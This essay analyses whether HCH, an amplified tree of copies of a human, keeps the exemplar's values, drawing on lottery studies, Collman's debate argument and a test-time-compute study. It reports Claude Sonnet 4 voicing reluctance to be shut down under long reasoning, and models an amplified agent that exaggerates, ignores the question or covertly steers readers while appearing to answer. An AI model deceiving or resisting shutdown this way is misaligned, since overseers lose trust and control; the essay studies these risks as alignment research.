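Suppose that replacing a town's lead pipes is worth 60 to H, while treating the water is worth 100 if it works and 0 if it doesn't, with even odds. If he chooses now, he recommends replacement, because treatment has an expected value of only 50. If he first works out whether treatment would work, he can expect $0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times 60 = 80$, so the investigation is worth 20 before subtracting the value of his time. At his desk it would take 30 hours, which he values at 1 each, so he doesn't investigate. In the tree he gives up almost nothing by spending those hours, so he investigates and half the time recommends treatment, even though he wants the same things in both places.

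In the tree, he would investigate even a treatment with a 1% chance of working. That investigation is worth only 0.4, which wouldn't justify half an hour at his desk. But if treatment could never be worth more than 50, no result would change his recommendation, so the investigation would be worth nothing, however little effort it took. It would also be worth nothing if the answer depended on a water sample that nobody had taken, since the copies can't take one.

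So extra copies change H's decisions mainly on close or uncertain questions that someone could settle by reading and thinking. This narrows the critic's claim considerably. Where H already has good reason to be confident, or where the evidence is missing, he would probably recommend the same thing with 111,110 helpers as with none.

Estimating the value of a computation also takes thought. Russell and Wefald simplified the problem by estimating the value of one step at a time, which can miss computations that matter only in combination. If a plan is safe unless two assumptions are both wrong, checking either one alone may never seem worthwhile. A person with thousands of copies can have copies check both without first working out whether he should.

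The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths applied similar reasoning to people, in what they call resource-rational analysis. They treat many mental shortcuts as sensible uses of a slow brain. For example, people often guess a quantity by starting from a number they have just heard and adjusting it, and they tend to stop adjusting too soon. Stopping early can be reasonable if a closer guess isn't worth the time. On this view, H should drop some of his shortcuts when he can do more thinking, but only the tree as a whole can do more. Each copy has the same brain and the same hour as before, so he would presumably keep rounding off and jumping to conclusions, and any extra thoroughness would have to come from how the copies divide the work.

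### What H would now try to do

For the researcher with a disease to cure, a bigger budget meant she guarded her time less and did more checking and record-keeping. HCH brings similar changes and some odd ones. H no longer has to limit how much work goes into a question, and can have copies spend 100 hours on a detail he would have skipped at his desk. But he does have to keep his answers short, because whoever receives them has only an hour. If a copy sends up a ten-page answer that took 50 hours to produce, the time it takes to read matters much more than the time spent producing it.

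Checking becomes easy enough to be routine. If a copy slips up 5% of the time and three copies work out each figure independently, at least two of them will be wrong only about 0.7% of the time. But exact copies who get the same question in identical rooms would presumably make the same slip. To get independent checks, H has to vary the wording or request different methods, which he had no reason to do before. More checks may not help at all where H has a false belief. For example, if he believes that boiling water removes lead, every copy will believe it too unless they think to look it up.

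At his desk, H can write vague notes because only he has to read them. In weak HCH, a copy who doesn't understand a question can't ask the sender what it means. If an ambiguity delays each of 100,000 copies by five minutes, they lose more than 8,300 hours in total, or about four working years. If one copy reports the cost per house and another the cost per metre of pipe, the copy who adds them up gets a meaningless total. H therefore has a strong reason to write clear instructions, settle units and definitions in advance and keep records in one format, even if he has never been tidy.

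The biggest change for H is that he can act only by writing. If he wants a town's children to stop drinking lead, he can't phone the council, test the water, speak at a meeting or buy filters, as he could outside the building. The tree helps him choose which answer to type, but it doesn't add to the answers he could give, since he could have typed any answer of the same length on his own.

Everything H still wants from the outside world therefore depends on what the reader does with his answer, so being understood and believed matters even more to him than before. He also has far more time to work on it. Hardly anyone spends 500 hours on a paragraph, but the tree could draft it 200 ways and have copies judge how the reader would take each version. This needn't be sinister, since a careful doctor also thinks about how a patient will take the news. But the extra computation makes H more persuasive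 without giving him any other way to help. For copies further down, the reader is another copy of H, whose habits and weaknesses they know as well as their own.

### Lottery winners

Nobody has put a person in HCH, so evidence about how people's goals respond to new resources has to come from elsewhere, such as lotteries, which make some people much richer at random. Money is only an analogy for computation, because it lets winners do more without helping them think, while the tree only helps H think.

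Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, studied Swedish lottery players between the ages of 21 and 64. They sorted 247,425 observations into groups within which chance alone determined how much each person won. Winners' yearly earnings before tax fell by about 1.1% of the prize, and the effect lasted more than ten years. Someone who won a million kronor, or about $140,000, earned about 11,000 kronor less each year, which is 5.5% of average earnings. Most of the drop came from working fewer hours, and winners were no more likely to change employer, industry or occupation.

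Americans respond more strongly to a windfall than Europeans do. In *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2024) used tax records from 1999 to 2016 to compare lottery winners' earnings before and after their wins. For every $100 of extra wealth, households earned about $2.30 less a year, ranging from $1.30 in the lowest quarter of incomes to $3.10 in the highest. Each extra dollar of unearned income reduced a household's earnings by about 50 cents. The researchers note that European estimates are noticeably smaller even on comparable measures, so the response to a windfall evidently depends on where people live.

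For most people, working for pay is largely an instrumental goal, and these winners pursued it less once they needed it less. The change was modest, particularly in Sweden, but so were the prizes. A million kronor was about six times a typical Swede's annual disposable income, while the five-level tree multiplies H's hour by 111,111. The lottery results support the critic on the direction of the change but provide very little evidence about its size.

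Attitudes changed less. In *Pocketbook Politics* (2024), Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues analysed the opinions of 3,362 Swedish lottery players, surveyed 5 to 22 years after the draw. The survey's instructions didn't mention lotteries. For every $100,000 won, opposition to taxes on capital rose by 0.044 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant effect. The survey also measured moral values, with seven questions about whether various behaviours are defensible. The estimates for views on redistribution (−0.001) and moral values (0.005, with a standard error of 0.015) did not differ significantly from zero.

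Winning money changed attitudes to a wealth tax more than attitudes to other capital taxes. Under the old Swedish rules, a wealth tax would have cost someone who won $100,000 up to $803 a year, so the change looks more like winners protecting their money than caring about different things. This roughly fits the idea that instrumental goals change with a person's resources and terminal values mostly don't, although survey answers about taxes and morals are crude measures of either.

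Powdthavee and Oswald (2014), in *Does Money Make People Right-Wing and Inegalitarian?*, found more change in Britain, using a national panel that asked the same people about their politics every year. People who won more tended to shift further right, and winners were more sympathetic to the view that ordinary people already get a fair share of society's wealth. But the key evidence comes from 541 observations of wins above £500, and the panel didn't record how often people played. Powdthavee and Oswald favour self-interest as an explanation, which is plausible for a fortune but less so for £500. The Swedish winners also placed themselves slightly further right, by 0.022 standard deviations per $100,000, though Brännlund and colleagues could not distinguish this from chance.

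In an American experiment, a non-profit gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. According to *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, their political preferences largely stayed the same. Cesarini, Isen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Wealth Inhibit Criminal Behavior?*, detected no significant effect of lottery wealth on criminal convictions in Sweden or imprisonment in the United States. This is mildly reassuring about an H who starts out honest, but a lottery prize doesn't come with thousands of helpers or much power over other people.

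### Giving a language model longer to think

With a language model, an experimenter can keep the question the same and vary the amount of thinking directly. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) did this in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* with nine models, including several from Anthropic and OpenAI that newer ones have since replaced. For most of the models, they used prompts ranging from "don't think" to "ultrathink" and a limit on the number of tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write). For OpenAI's models, they used the built-in low, medium and high settings. In another version, they let each model choose how long to reason, then ranked five of its answers to each question from shortest to longest.

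Questions in one task mentioned, for example, an apple and an orange, added irrelevant probabilities or computer code, and asked how many fruits there were. The answer was always two. When the distraction was mathematical, Claude Opus 4 got nearly all the questions right with little or no reasoning but only 85–90% with long reasoning, whether or not the experimenters had set a reasoning budget. With five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. R1's fall is harder to interpret because it appeared only when the model chose how long to reason, and difficulty with a question may lead a model to reason for longer.

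These models did worse with more resources, at least on questions that included irrelevant material, although the formula for $V(R)$ implies that an agent never does. A copy of H who has to read ten long answers might have the same trouble.

In another task, the models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were the best guide, but as Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress. Showing it other students' habits and actual grades largely corrected this. Longer reasoning can therefore lead a model away from a sensible first guess, and a tree that can't collect new data may have no real cases to correct it.

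In the task closest to instrumental goals, models chose from a set of answers about how they felt about being switched off. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that expressed willingness to be switched off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose slightly for OpenAI's o3, from 72% to 76%, and stayed at 71–72% for R1. Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any sense of self-preservation when it answered without reasoning, but with a large reasoning budget it often expressed reluctance to stop, while questioning whether the reluctance was real. Most of the other safety tasks gave flat or noisy results.

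Sonnet 4's answers do not show that self-preservation, which is on Bostrom's list, appears as a convergent instrumental goal once a model has enough computation. The models had no project that a shutdown would have interrupted, and they only had to pick an answer. Gema and colleagues also lengthened a single train of thought, which is closer to giving H more time to think than to giving him copies. A direct test of the critic's claim would give a model the same long project with a small and a large computing budget, and record which subgoals it adopted and dropped.

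## When unchanged values lead to an answer other than the one requested

Udell inferred that the tree would be honest because H is honest, and the critic replied with the comparison to a trillion dollars. H has probably never had much to gain by misleading anyone at his desk, so his record of honesty is consistent with several different characters. People with those characters might behave quite differently in the tree without any change in their values.

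### Honesty as an end and as a means

Suppose an organisation is choosing between two researchers, Ruth and Martin, who have both been honest throughout their careers. Ruth hates deceiving people and would be ashamed of it even if nobody ever knew. Martin is honest because his work depends on his reputation. Let $g$ be what a researcher would gain, by their own values, from misleading the reader. Let $c$ be the expected cost of getting caught, and $h$ how much honesty matters to them for its own sake. They will mislead the reader if

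$$g > c + h.$$

At their desks, $g$ might be 5 and $c$ might be 20 for both of them, while $h$ is 100 for Ruth and 0 for Martin, so both tell the truth. In the five-level tree, $g$ might rise to 60 because more depends on the answer, and $c$ might fall to 10 because copies have checked every draft for anything suspicious. Martin now misleads the reader, while Ruth still tells the truth.

Udell's inference works for Ruth but fails for Martin, even though his copies share his values exactly. The organisation could watch the two at work for years without learning which was which. Even Ruth would mislead the reader if $g$ rose above 110. Only someone who never weighs honesty against anything else is safe at every value of $g$, and such people are rare, since most of us would lie to a man with a knife who asked where a friend was hiding.

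The consequences of getting caught wouldn't necessarily be milder. People who caught the tree lying would probably stop using it, and H might care about that more than he ever cared about his reputation. On the other hand, a copy four levels down will never meet anyone, whereas the researcher in Udell's story has to walk back into the lobby and face his colleagues.

The critic's example of an instrumental reason to mislead was that the people asking might be "moral monsters" whom H has too little time to win over honestly. H could also have such a reason in a milder case. Suppose the town council votes on its lead pipes tomorrow, and the copies have concluded that treating the water will probably fail. H expects the council to gamble on treatment if he writes "probably" and to replace the pipes if he writes "certainly". He has a reason to exaggerate only because he cares about the town's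 children. That concern makes $g$ large, so if the organisation chose a kinder person, it would get someone more tempted to exaggerate, unless that person also had a larger $h$.

### The capital of France

An H who never wrote anything false could still fail to do what people asked. In the critic's example, someone asks HCH for the capital of France, and H knows that the output "42" will save the world and that any other output will doom it. H would write "42", so HCH will too, if it works as intended. The critic concluded that HCH fails at task alignment here "precisely because it is aligned". Task alignment means doing the assigned task the way the assigner wants, without substituting a better one, whereas HCH does what H would do.

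The critic admitted that the example was contrived. But Udell had claimed that HCH would make a serious effort at whatever question it received, and one exception is enough to show that this doesn't follow from the survival of H's values. It doesn't show how often exceptions would arise. One could also redescribe the task as giving the best response to a piece of text, rather than answering the question. The critic accepted this as long as we apply it every time. HCH is then a system that takes in text and puts out text, and H decides whether the output answers anything.

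The critic's more practical example is that we might ask the wrong question. Suppose an accurate answer to our question would improve the world by $x$, while an accurate answer to the best question HCH could think of would improve it by $1000x$. He expected an aligned HCH to answer the better question. We could ask HCH which question to ask next, but then it would be choosing the questions as well as answering them, and he remarked that if anything in that arrangement is a tool, it is us.

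### The question-ignoring argument

Joe Collman worked out this line of thought in detail for debate in *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question*. Training rewards whichever AI system the human judge declares the winner, so the debaters learn to produce whatever persuades the judge. In Collman's example, the judge asks what 2 + 2 makes, and Alice answers "4". Collman thinks Bob wins by describing something people could do immediately to make human extinction less likely and arguing convincingly that the judge should reward him for it.

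His argument assumes a judge who cares about consequences. Whatever the instructions, such a judge chooses the verdict he thinks would do the most good by his own values. This assumption doesn't hold for everyone, but it probably holds for many of the people an alignment project would pick.

Collman next assumes that once the stakes are high enough, the judge will act on that private question and stop following the instructions. In his analogy, someone has asked when to have lunch in a building that is on fire. One debater says there's a fire, the other suggests one o'clock, and hardly anyone would give the prize to the second debater.

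He then claims that with perfect play the stakes are always high, because a debater who knows enough always has something enormously valuable to say. This is much less clear for debaters who are merely very good. Collman guesses that trouble starts soon after the system gets better than its users at choosing the next question. He expects it to develop gradually, with answers that first clarify or extend the question, then add something to it, and finally ignore it.

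The most valuable message will also usually have nothing to do with the question. This is obvious when the question is 2 + 2, but less so when people have chosen it carefully, since they tend to ask about things that matter. Even then, the argument fails only if their question is close to the best one available, and few people would claim that about their own questions.

Finally, the judge needs a reason to declare Bob the winner. A commenter objected that a judge can read Bob's plan, act on it and still give the point to Alice because her answer is correct. Collman agreed, which is why his argument relies on training. The judge already has Bob's information by the time of the verdict, but a win for Bob teaches the system to volunteer such information in future. If the judge knew that training was over and had no other convincing reason to reward Bob, Collman would expect the debaters to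 go back to answering the question.

The commenter then argued that if rewarding Bob is a bad idea, a rational judge will see that and refuse, so either there is no problem or somebody has fooled the judge. Collman replied that the practice is harmful because it makes failures harder to detect. If a well-functioning system sometimes ignores the question for good reasons, an ignored question is only weak evidence that something has gone wrong. A judge might also agree that the practice is undesirable in general and still think that today is an exception. This seems a good reply, though it replaces a claim about what the system will do with a more modest one about how well anyone can monitor it.

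Collman was over 99% confident that perfect debaters would have this problem if the judge cares about consequences. He was only 70% confident that the problem would both matter in practice and have no trivial fix.

HCH has no judge and no second debater. The copy at the top writes one text, and people outside can't read or use anything he leaves out. The commenter's first objection is therefore much weaker for HCH, and the argument no longer needs the premise about training. HCH is safer in another respect, because no debater is trying to talk the copy at the top out of answering. He would have to come up with that idea himself and spend some of his ten subquestions on finding out what else the world needs to hear.

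### What H gives up by answering

Suppose H values the requested answer at $x$ and the best message he could send instead at $kx$. Let $T$ be the value he expects from staying reliable, which he loses if he ignores the question. If he can send only one of the two, he answers as asked only if $x + T \ge kx$, or

$$T \ge (k-1)x.$$

At his desk, H might know something worth twice as much as the answer to his employer's question. Then $k = 2$, and he answers if $T$, the value to him of his employer's continued trust, is at least $x$, as it easily might be. In the tree, with the critic's figure of $k = 1000$, $T$ has to be at least $999x$ for him to answer. So H could answer dutifully at his desk and ignore the question in the tree, even with the same values and the same $T$ in both places.

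But $T$ would probably grow too, because people would have far more to gain from a reliable tree than from one reliable man. If every future question is worth $x$ and ignoring this one would end the arrangement, $T$ reaches $999x$ when H expects at least 999 more questions. If ignoring it has only a 10% chance of ending the arrangement, he needs to expect 9,990. A busy organisation might ask that many, so it's not obvious that $k$ would outgrow $T$.

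The figure of 1,000 was only an illustration, and there are reasons to expect less. People who asked about pipes and received a plan for world peace might well throw it away. If the chance that they act on a message worth $1000x$ is 1 in 200, sending it is worth only $5x$, and $T$ need only reach $4x$. The tree also has to find the message, and its copies all have the same library.

H may not have to choose between the two for good, either. Suppose that if he answers now, people will ask for the other message later, and the delay destroys a fraction $d$ of its value. He then answers first if $x + T \ge dkx$, which gives

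$$T \ge (dk-1)x.$$

If the delay reduces the message's value by 1%, the required $T$ falls from $999x$ to $9x$. If the reduction is 0.1% or less, H answers first even if his reliability is worth nothing. An organisation could therefore remove most of the temptation by asking after each answer whether there's anything else it should know. This makes the tree less of a tool, as the critic pointed out, but it keeps the unrequested material in a separate reply.

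Collman considered the objection that the judge could simply wait. He replied that, by his very rough estimate, the expansion of the universe puts about two stars a second permanently out of reach, and with them an expected $10^{20}$ potential lives. He thinks the expected loss from the risk of extinction is far larger. For an H who counts all those lives in full, even a tiny $d$ means an enormous loss, while an H who mostly cares about people alive today would not be moved at all. Whether H has any reason to hurry therefore depends, again, on whether his values are insatiable.

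If both messages fit in the output, sending both is worth $(k+1)x$, and H has no reason to leave out the answer. Bob could have said "4" and then explained his plan. Collman noticed this and assumed a limit on the output's length, so that every word answering the question displaces a word about something more valuable. Suppose H has 1,000 words and can fill them with ten messages of 100 words each. If the least valuable message is worth $50x$, its words are worth $0.5x$ each on average, so he'd cut one to make room for "Paris". If it is worth $500x$, its words are worth $5x$ each, and he'd leave "Paris" out. The critic imagined a queue of 100,000 questions more important than ours, in which case even a one-word answer might be left out. With a shorter queue or a higher limit, the conflict mostly disappears for short answers, but not for a 900-word cost estimate for new pipes.

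More space doesn't help if the messages interfere with each other, as they do when any output except "42" is fatal. It also doesn't help if H thinks the answer itself would do harm, because then he'd rather leave it out.

Relying on $T$ has another problem. H loses the reader's trust only if the reader notices that he has ignored the question. He could keep that trust by writing something that looks like an answer about pipes but steers the council towards whatever he thinks best. Wanting to seem reliable therefore discourages him from changing the subject openly but may encourage him to do it secretly. Valuing honesty as an end would stop him. A tree of Ruths might sometimes decline a question, which is inconvenient, but it would say so.

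### Whether a meek assistant would have this problem

Udell defended his hope for a meek research assistant by comparing two ways to build a powerful system. We could give it the values we would have after ideal reflection and let it pursue them, or build one that defers to us and be very careful about what we ask it to do. A deferential system will waste its effort on a bad question, but he thought that was acceptable in a first assistant.

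The critic agreed that a meek hierarchy would be fine, but he hadn't seen an argument that IDA, the training method whose limit is HCH, would produce one. The reason to expect the hierarchy to be aligned is that it imitates H. A meek hierarchy would have to stop imitating H whenever H would rather do something other than what was asked. Its safety would then need another explanation, which the critic couldn't supply.

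Christiano's plan offers another explanation. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* tells readers to picture a corrigible assistant, rather than a human, in each box of HCH. Such an assistant is disposed to help its overseer, keep them informed and stay open to their correction. It is also extremely cautious about whether it is really helping, so it checks with its overseer when it isn't sure what they would approve of. Christiano suspects that corrigibility has a simple core that people could teach to an AI system. He also thinks it reinforces itself, because an agent that worries about its mistakes will want to get better at finding them. He accepts that corrigibility might be fragile or impossible to learn safely, which would make him far more pessimistic about the whole plan. It's also unclear whether corrigibility would survive the division of a job into thousands of small tasks.

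If a corrigible assistant came across a message worth $1000x$ while working on the pipes, it would presumably finish the job and add a line asking whether anyone wanted to hear about something more important. This would cause very little delay. The assistant might do badly with "42", where there is no time to ask, but that seems acceptable if it leaves the choice to its overseer everywhere else.

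Collman conceded that arguments from human motives may not apply when the nodes are corrigible assistants. I think this is the best reply for a defender of HCH, but it doesn't support Udell's inference. Udell trusted the tree because its nodes would answer as the exemplar would. If the nodes are assistants trained mainly to help their operators, the tree's safety depends on whether that training succeeded, and the exemplar's values matter much less.

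According to the FAQ, the assistant learns to act in ways that people would rate highly in the short term, for example on a scale from 1 to 5. Collman meant his argument to cover any system that learns from human approval. An operator who asks about pipes and gets something wonderful instead might give it a 5, and the assistant would learn to send more of the same. This isn't task alignment, though it would be harmless if the operator is right to be pleased.

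### Christiano's answer on H's motives

A questioner raised a similar worry in Christiano's *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session in 2021. The questioner argued that every H will value some things more than the assigned task, and that the more capable the system is, the more good he forgoes by sticking to the task. Eventually "every H would have their price". The questioner was most confident of this for rational and altruistic people, who are the ones we would want to copy. An H who abandoned the question would usually send something true and useful, but he might deceive us for our own good, and we would have trouble telling that from malicious deception.

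Christiano mostly didn't think this was a major issue, though he wasn't sure exactly where he disagreed. His H is a working process with contractors, supervisors and a lot of discussion about difficult cases, unlike a lone man in a locked room. The developers would collect human answers to the kinds of questions that matter, so they wouldn't have to guess how H might behave in strange new circumstances. The feared situation could arise only if the models were offering the staff something like bribes or threats. People would notice, rate those models lower and coach the staff.

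This reply is strong for the early stages of a project. A contractor checking the price of pipe has no message to send that would save the world, so $k$ is close to 1, and a supervisor down the corridor makes $T$ rather immediate. The reply is weaker for later rounds, when the same contractor has powerful assistants. The questioner answered that the worry was about persuasion more than extortion. If a model gives the staff a sound argument that something else matters more than the task, the supervisors may be convinced too. Collman had made the same point about debate, where adding overseers only means that a debater has to persuade them as well as the judge.

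Christiano also said that H makes few value judgements, and that the people involved don't need to be especially wise or creative because they are only helping to build a process that responds sensibly to evidence. The questioner replied that when H can write whatever he likes, every answer is implicitly a value judgement. That is true, but most of these judgements would be trivial. A copy near the bottom of the tree who has to read a price from a table sees too little of the project to have a better idea of what to do with it. The copy at the top sees the whole question and writes the final text, so it would matter most if that copy wrote about something else.

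Christiano also did not see what H would be giving up. He said that contractors sometimes do sloppy work, and that their errors can be worse than random, but that developers can monitor this and it falls far short of turning the system against its users. He was more worried that machine learning could optimise outputs so heavily that they would lead any human to behave badly, whatever that person's motives. The questioner explained that H would be giving up a chance to do good, because with huge resources the most beneficial message would often do more good than a direct answer.

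The questioner conceded that they had thought too much about an isolated human and too little about a process, but still felt there was a significant issue. One remaining concern was that if H gives direct answers only to avoid being thrown off the project, a trained model might learn that motive along with the answers. The questioner planned to write up the concern more precisely and admitted that it might go away when they tried.

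### Making H stick to the task

Udell's critic returned to the subject the following year and still hadn't seen a solid argument. The critic thought that checking each output and rejecting any that strays from the question didn't address the problem, because it leaves H's motives unchanged. H will attempt some departures from the task less often, since the check makes them less effective. But if he knows that only "42" can save the world and the rules forbid him to write it, he will try to convey "42" by whatever means the rules allow.

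Limiting the form of the answer works better. Collman thought that yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions would remove the problem for practical purposes. But these formats make the system much less useful, and they can be unsafe when the right response is to point out a mistake in the question. For example, "Should the council replace the pipes this year or next?" has no good answer if the pipes turn out to be plastic.

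One could instead pick an H who does the job he agreed to do as a matter of principle. Collman considered such a judge, whom he called Kant 2.0, and had two doubts. A clever debater might argue the judge out of his principles, and we might not want to base a powerful system on the values of someone who would discuss lunch in a burning building because that was his job.

Collman was perhaps too quick to dismiss this option. A court interpreter translates what a witness says, even when she thinks he is ruining his own case, because that is her job. She would still shout if she saw smoke. For someone like her, sticking to the task has a value of its own, $s$, and she answers as asked whenever $T + s \ge (k-1)x$. If $s$ were large, she would answer nearly all ordinary questions as asked and depart from the task only when $k$ was extraordinary. That isn't the guarantee Udell wanted, but it's much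 better than an H who recalculates every time.

The critic was concerned about extraordinary cases. The closest thing to an argument he had seen was that IDA would be capable enough to do its job before H had any strong reason to depart from the task. He thought this might be true but found it too vague. If people asked for the information they needed to finish building a much more powerful AI, H might go very quickly from having no reason to depart from the task to having an obvious one, just as the project reached its goal. It wouldn't help much if the new AI took years to build, since H could foresee how much depended on his answer. H wouldn't even have to ignore the question. He could answer it in many ways, with very different consequences for the world, and could pick the one he liked best. The critic added that he might be thinking about all this poorly, and Udell did not reply.

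## Whether a copy keeps the original's values

HCH copies H perfectly by definition, so any change has to come from something other than the copying. Udell was sure that H's values, at least, would be the same in the tree as at his desk, while his critic was only somewhat confident. Even with the same values, H might still exaggerate or change the subject.

### Why an hour is not long enough to become someone else

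A copy of H starts with H's memories, habits and loyalties. If H hates cruelty when the copy is made, the copy hates it too, and few people lose a conviction like that within an hour. People's values mostly change over years, through marriages, jobs, illnesses and children, which a copy in a locked room does not experience.

Starting afresh for every question also helps. Suppose an hour of thinking shifts a person's values by a small random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$. After $n$ consecutive hours, the standard deviation is $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. If one man did all 111,111 hours of the five-level tree's work, his values would typically end up about $333\sigma$ from where they began. A copy in weak HCH typically moves only about $\sigma$, because he begins where H began. The advantage is smaller in strong HCH, where a copy can build up a history. In either version, a copy could pass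 his shift on to whoever reads his answer.

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report on how an institution might keep its values for millions of years, suggests that one way to store values would be to store a whole person as an emulation, which is software that reproduces the workings of a particular brain. Error correction could keep the stored version exact more or less forever, but an emulation has to learn things to be useful. People seem to store their values as a jumble of heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought, so it's hard to be confident that new experiences would never shift them. The report therefore proposes starting a fresh copy for each important decision and telling it only what it needs to know, which is roughly what weak HCH does with every question.

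This seems to me a good argument for most questions. I am less sure about the copy at the top, because something he reads in his hour could change what he values. Each of the ten answers he receives can draw on 11,111 hours of work by copies who know exactly what moves him. If one of those answers contains an argument about what is worth wanting, it may be the most persuasive he has ever read.

### What "the same values" could mean

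Suppose Anna eats lamb, but a month of reading about farming would make her a vegetarian. An exact copy of Anna also orders lamb. The two agree in their present choices, meaning that they'd choose the same thing in the same situation. If only the copy then does the reading, they order different dishes, but they still agree in their reflective choices, because Anna would order what her copy orders if she had done the reading too.

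Anna might be delighted by how her copy has changed, or she might think that a month of pamphlets has made the copy self-righteous. Only the second case is value drift, in the sense of a change that the earlier self would not endorse.

Udell didn't say which of these he meant. His argument from how the exemplar answers questions works best for present choices. But someone who wants HCH to reveal H's enlightened judgement needs agreement in reflective choices, and someone who plans to act on HCH's answers would presumably also want H to endorse them.

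### Copies who want things for themselves

Two copies of a man who wants his own comfort have the same psychology and conflicting aims. If there is one blanket, each of them wants it for himself. Two copies of a woman who wants a disease cured have a single aim, and either would gladly hand the other the last test tube. Most people want things of both kinds. Write the utility of copy $i$ as

$$U_i = a\,s_i + b\,w,$$

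where $s_i$ is that copy's own comfort and $w$ is how well the shared project goes. Copying preserves $a$ and $b$, but $s_1$ and $s_2$ are different people's comfort.

Suppose H values a cure at 1,000 and ten minutes' rest at 1. At his desk, another ten minutes of checking would raise the chance of a cure by half a percentage point, which is worth 5 to him, so he checks. In the tree, the same effort from one of the 100,000 copies on the bottom level might raise it by only 0.0005 percentage points, which is worth 0.005, so the copy rests unless he reasons that the others will all do as he does. If they all rest and the effects add up, the chance of a cure falls by 50 percentage points. The copies' present choices match what H would do in their place, but H, who doesn't benefit from their rest, would be unlikely to endorse the result.

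The fullest discussion of this problem comes from people who expect emulations to do most of the world's work. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Carl Shulman (2010) imagined an employer who saves the state of an emulated worker at her most alert, runs a copy of it for each short job, and deletes the copy when the job is done. For jobs of under an hour or so, Shulman thought this might make an emulation several times more productive, but it would mean deleting enormous numbers of copies. He expected copies who cared mainly about themselves to try to escape. He thought they could be outcompeted by a "superorganism", a group of emulations willing to be deleted for one another's sake. The economist Robin Hanson, in *The Age of Em*, also expects most emulations to be temporary copies that end after a short task.

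A copy in HCH has a similar job, and whether he minds depends partly on his view of personal identity. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer leaned towards the view that the person dies. Shulman points out that the question was about someone's later self, and that a person might feel differently about a copy working in the next room. Someone who thinks psychological similarity is what matters could regard the end of his hour as no worse than forgetting an evening out. Others might accept it for a cause, as a soldier accepts the risk of death, provided another copy takes up their life afterwards.

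An organisation could look for an H with such views, though it would have to rely on what he says about a situation he has never been in. One forum commenter would like to think he'd cooperate with his copies but expects, I think rightly, that he would instinctively treat them as separate people. He imagines telling himself that he has worked harder than the others and deserves a little extra.

Shulman's paper also gives an example in which a person has a reason not to make exact copies of herself. A woman, A, creates two copies, B and C, and cares equally about both because both are her future selves. Suppose B can spare C three units of discomfort by accepting one herself. A wants her to do it, but B inherited A's concern for her own future selves, and C isn't one of B's future selves, so B refuses. A therefore has a reason to give B and C values that differ from her own beforehand, so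 that they care about each other and do what she wants.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replied that keeping values the same across many minds is harder and less useful than Shulman supposed. It is far from obvious that a mind's values can be separated from the rest of it. Copies who adapt to different jobs may come to want different things, and detecting and removing these differences could be expensive. An employer could avoid the problem by using only brief copies of one worker, but the worker who is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Weak HCH has this drawback, since copies of the same generalist, each new to the job, look up both the toxicology of lead and the price of pipe.

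Hanson also thought that ordinary contracts could do much of what Shulman wanted from shared values, because emulations can agree to the terms of their lives before being created. The same idea applies to HCH. If H promises at nine o'clock to work for an hour and then stop, every copy remembers having promised. That might be enough if H keeps his word even when doing so is against his interests, but it would do nothing if he kept promises only because he had to go on living among the people he'd made them to.

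The conflict is also milder in HCH as Christiano defined it than in an emulation business. His machine imitates a Hugh who has a home to return to and no reason to think he'll vanish at ten o'clock, so he has nothing to escape. Wanting to get home for dinner might make him hurry, but it doesn't set him against the other copies. This protection lasts only as long as he believes he is the original, and in the five-level tree that belief would be false for 111,110 of the 111,111 people. Christiano has acknowledged that an idealised person might conclude that he is probably in a simulation and change his behaviour, and that a selfish one might look after his idealised self instead of the person he was supposed to speak for.

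The organisation should not necessarily look for someone with no self-regard at all. Shulman describes two powers with weapons of mass destruction, either of which could destroy the other by striking first but would lose 90% of its own inhabitants in the retaliation. People who care about their own lives would find that terrible. A superorganism could replace the lost members from stored copies, and might regard the losses as routine. Fear for oneself sometimes stops people from doing dreadful things, and an H without it would need some other reason to hold back.

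### Values in situations they did not develop in

A program that has learned to recognise cows from photographs of fields may fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Researchers call this a distributional shift, meaning that the inputs differ from those the program learned from. They can also construct adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the program fail. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Wei Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be free of similar problems. Even an AI trying to help could cause them, for example by giving people so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up.

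In a forum discussion, he illustrated the point with a computer game in which a species of seemingly sentient creatures has evolved by accident. He asked whether it would be all right to shut the game down, whether saving it first would help, and whether saving it would still help if the player never meant to resume it. He also asked about a case where two copies of the game are running with identical creatures and the player stops only one. Gut feelings about killing come from a world in which nobody could save and restore a person, so it's unclear why they should be reliable here. Refusing to shut anything down also carries a risk, since it might waste resources that could do a great deal of good.

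H would have to answer very similar questions about himself. If the copies are people, he creates one every time he sends a question down the tube, and perhaps ends one every time he gets an answer. He might decide that this is monstrous and stop asking questions, or he might get used to it. Someone who has got used to ending a hundred thousand people an afternoon, even if they are all himself, may not be the best judge of how much a stranger's life is worth. (If HCH is only a definition, there are no copies to worry about, but H would still have to know that and believe it.)

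One participant in the discussion drew the opposite lesson and trusted gut feelings more than reflection. If a grand theory of society implies that a class of people has to die to bring about a golden age, he thought, we should trust the feeling that this is wrong over the theory. I think he is right about that case, but there have been many such theories in history, so the feeling is based on plenty of experience. Dai later suggested using instinct and reflection to check each other. That seems sensible, though in the game with the creatures we have little to base either on.

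The room gives some protection. Dai proposed that an idealised person could be safer than a real one if he lived as an emulation in familiar, supportive surroundings, with company, out of reach of anyone powerful who wanted to manipulate him. H's room has books and quiet but no company. Another participant would sooner trust people who are in a situation than people who reason about it from far away. Christiano replied that an idealised person could choose to have whatever experiences he thought would improve his judgement. Idealised people in general can do this, but an H with an hour and a library can't go and live in the town whose pipes he is considering.

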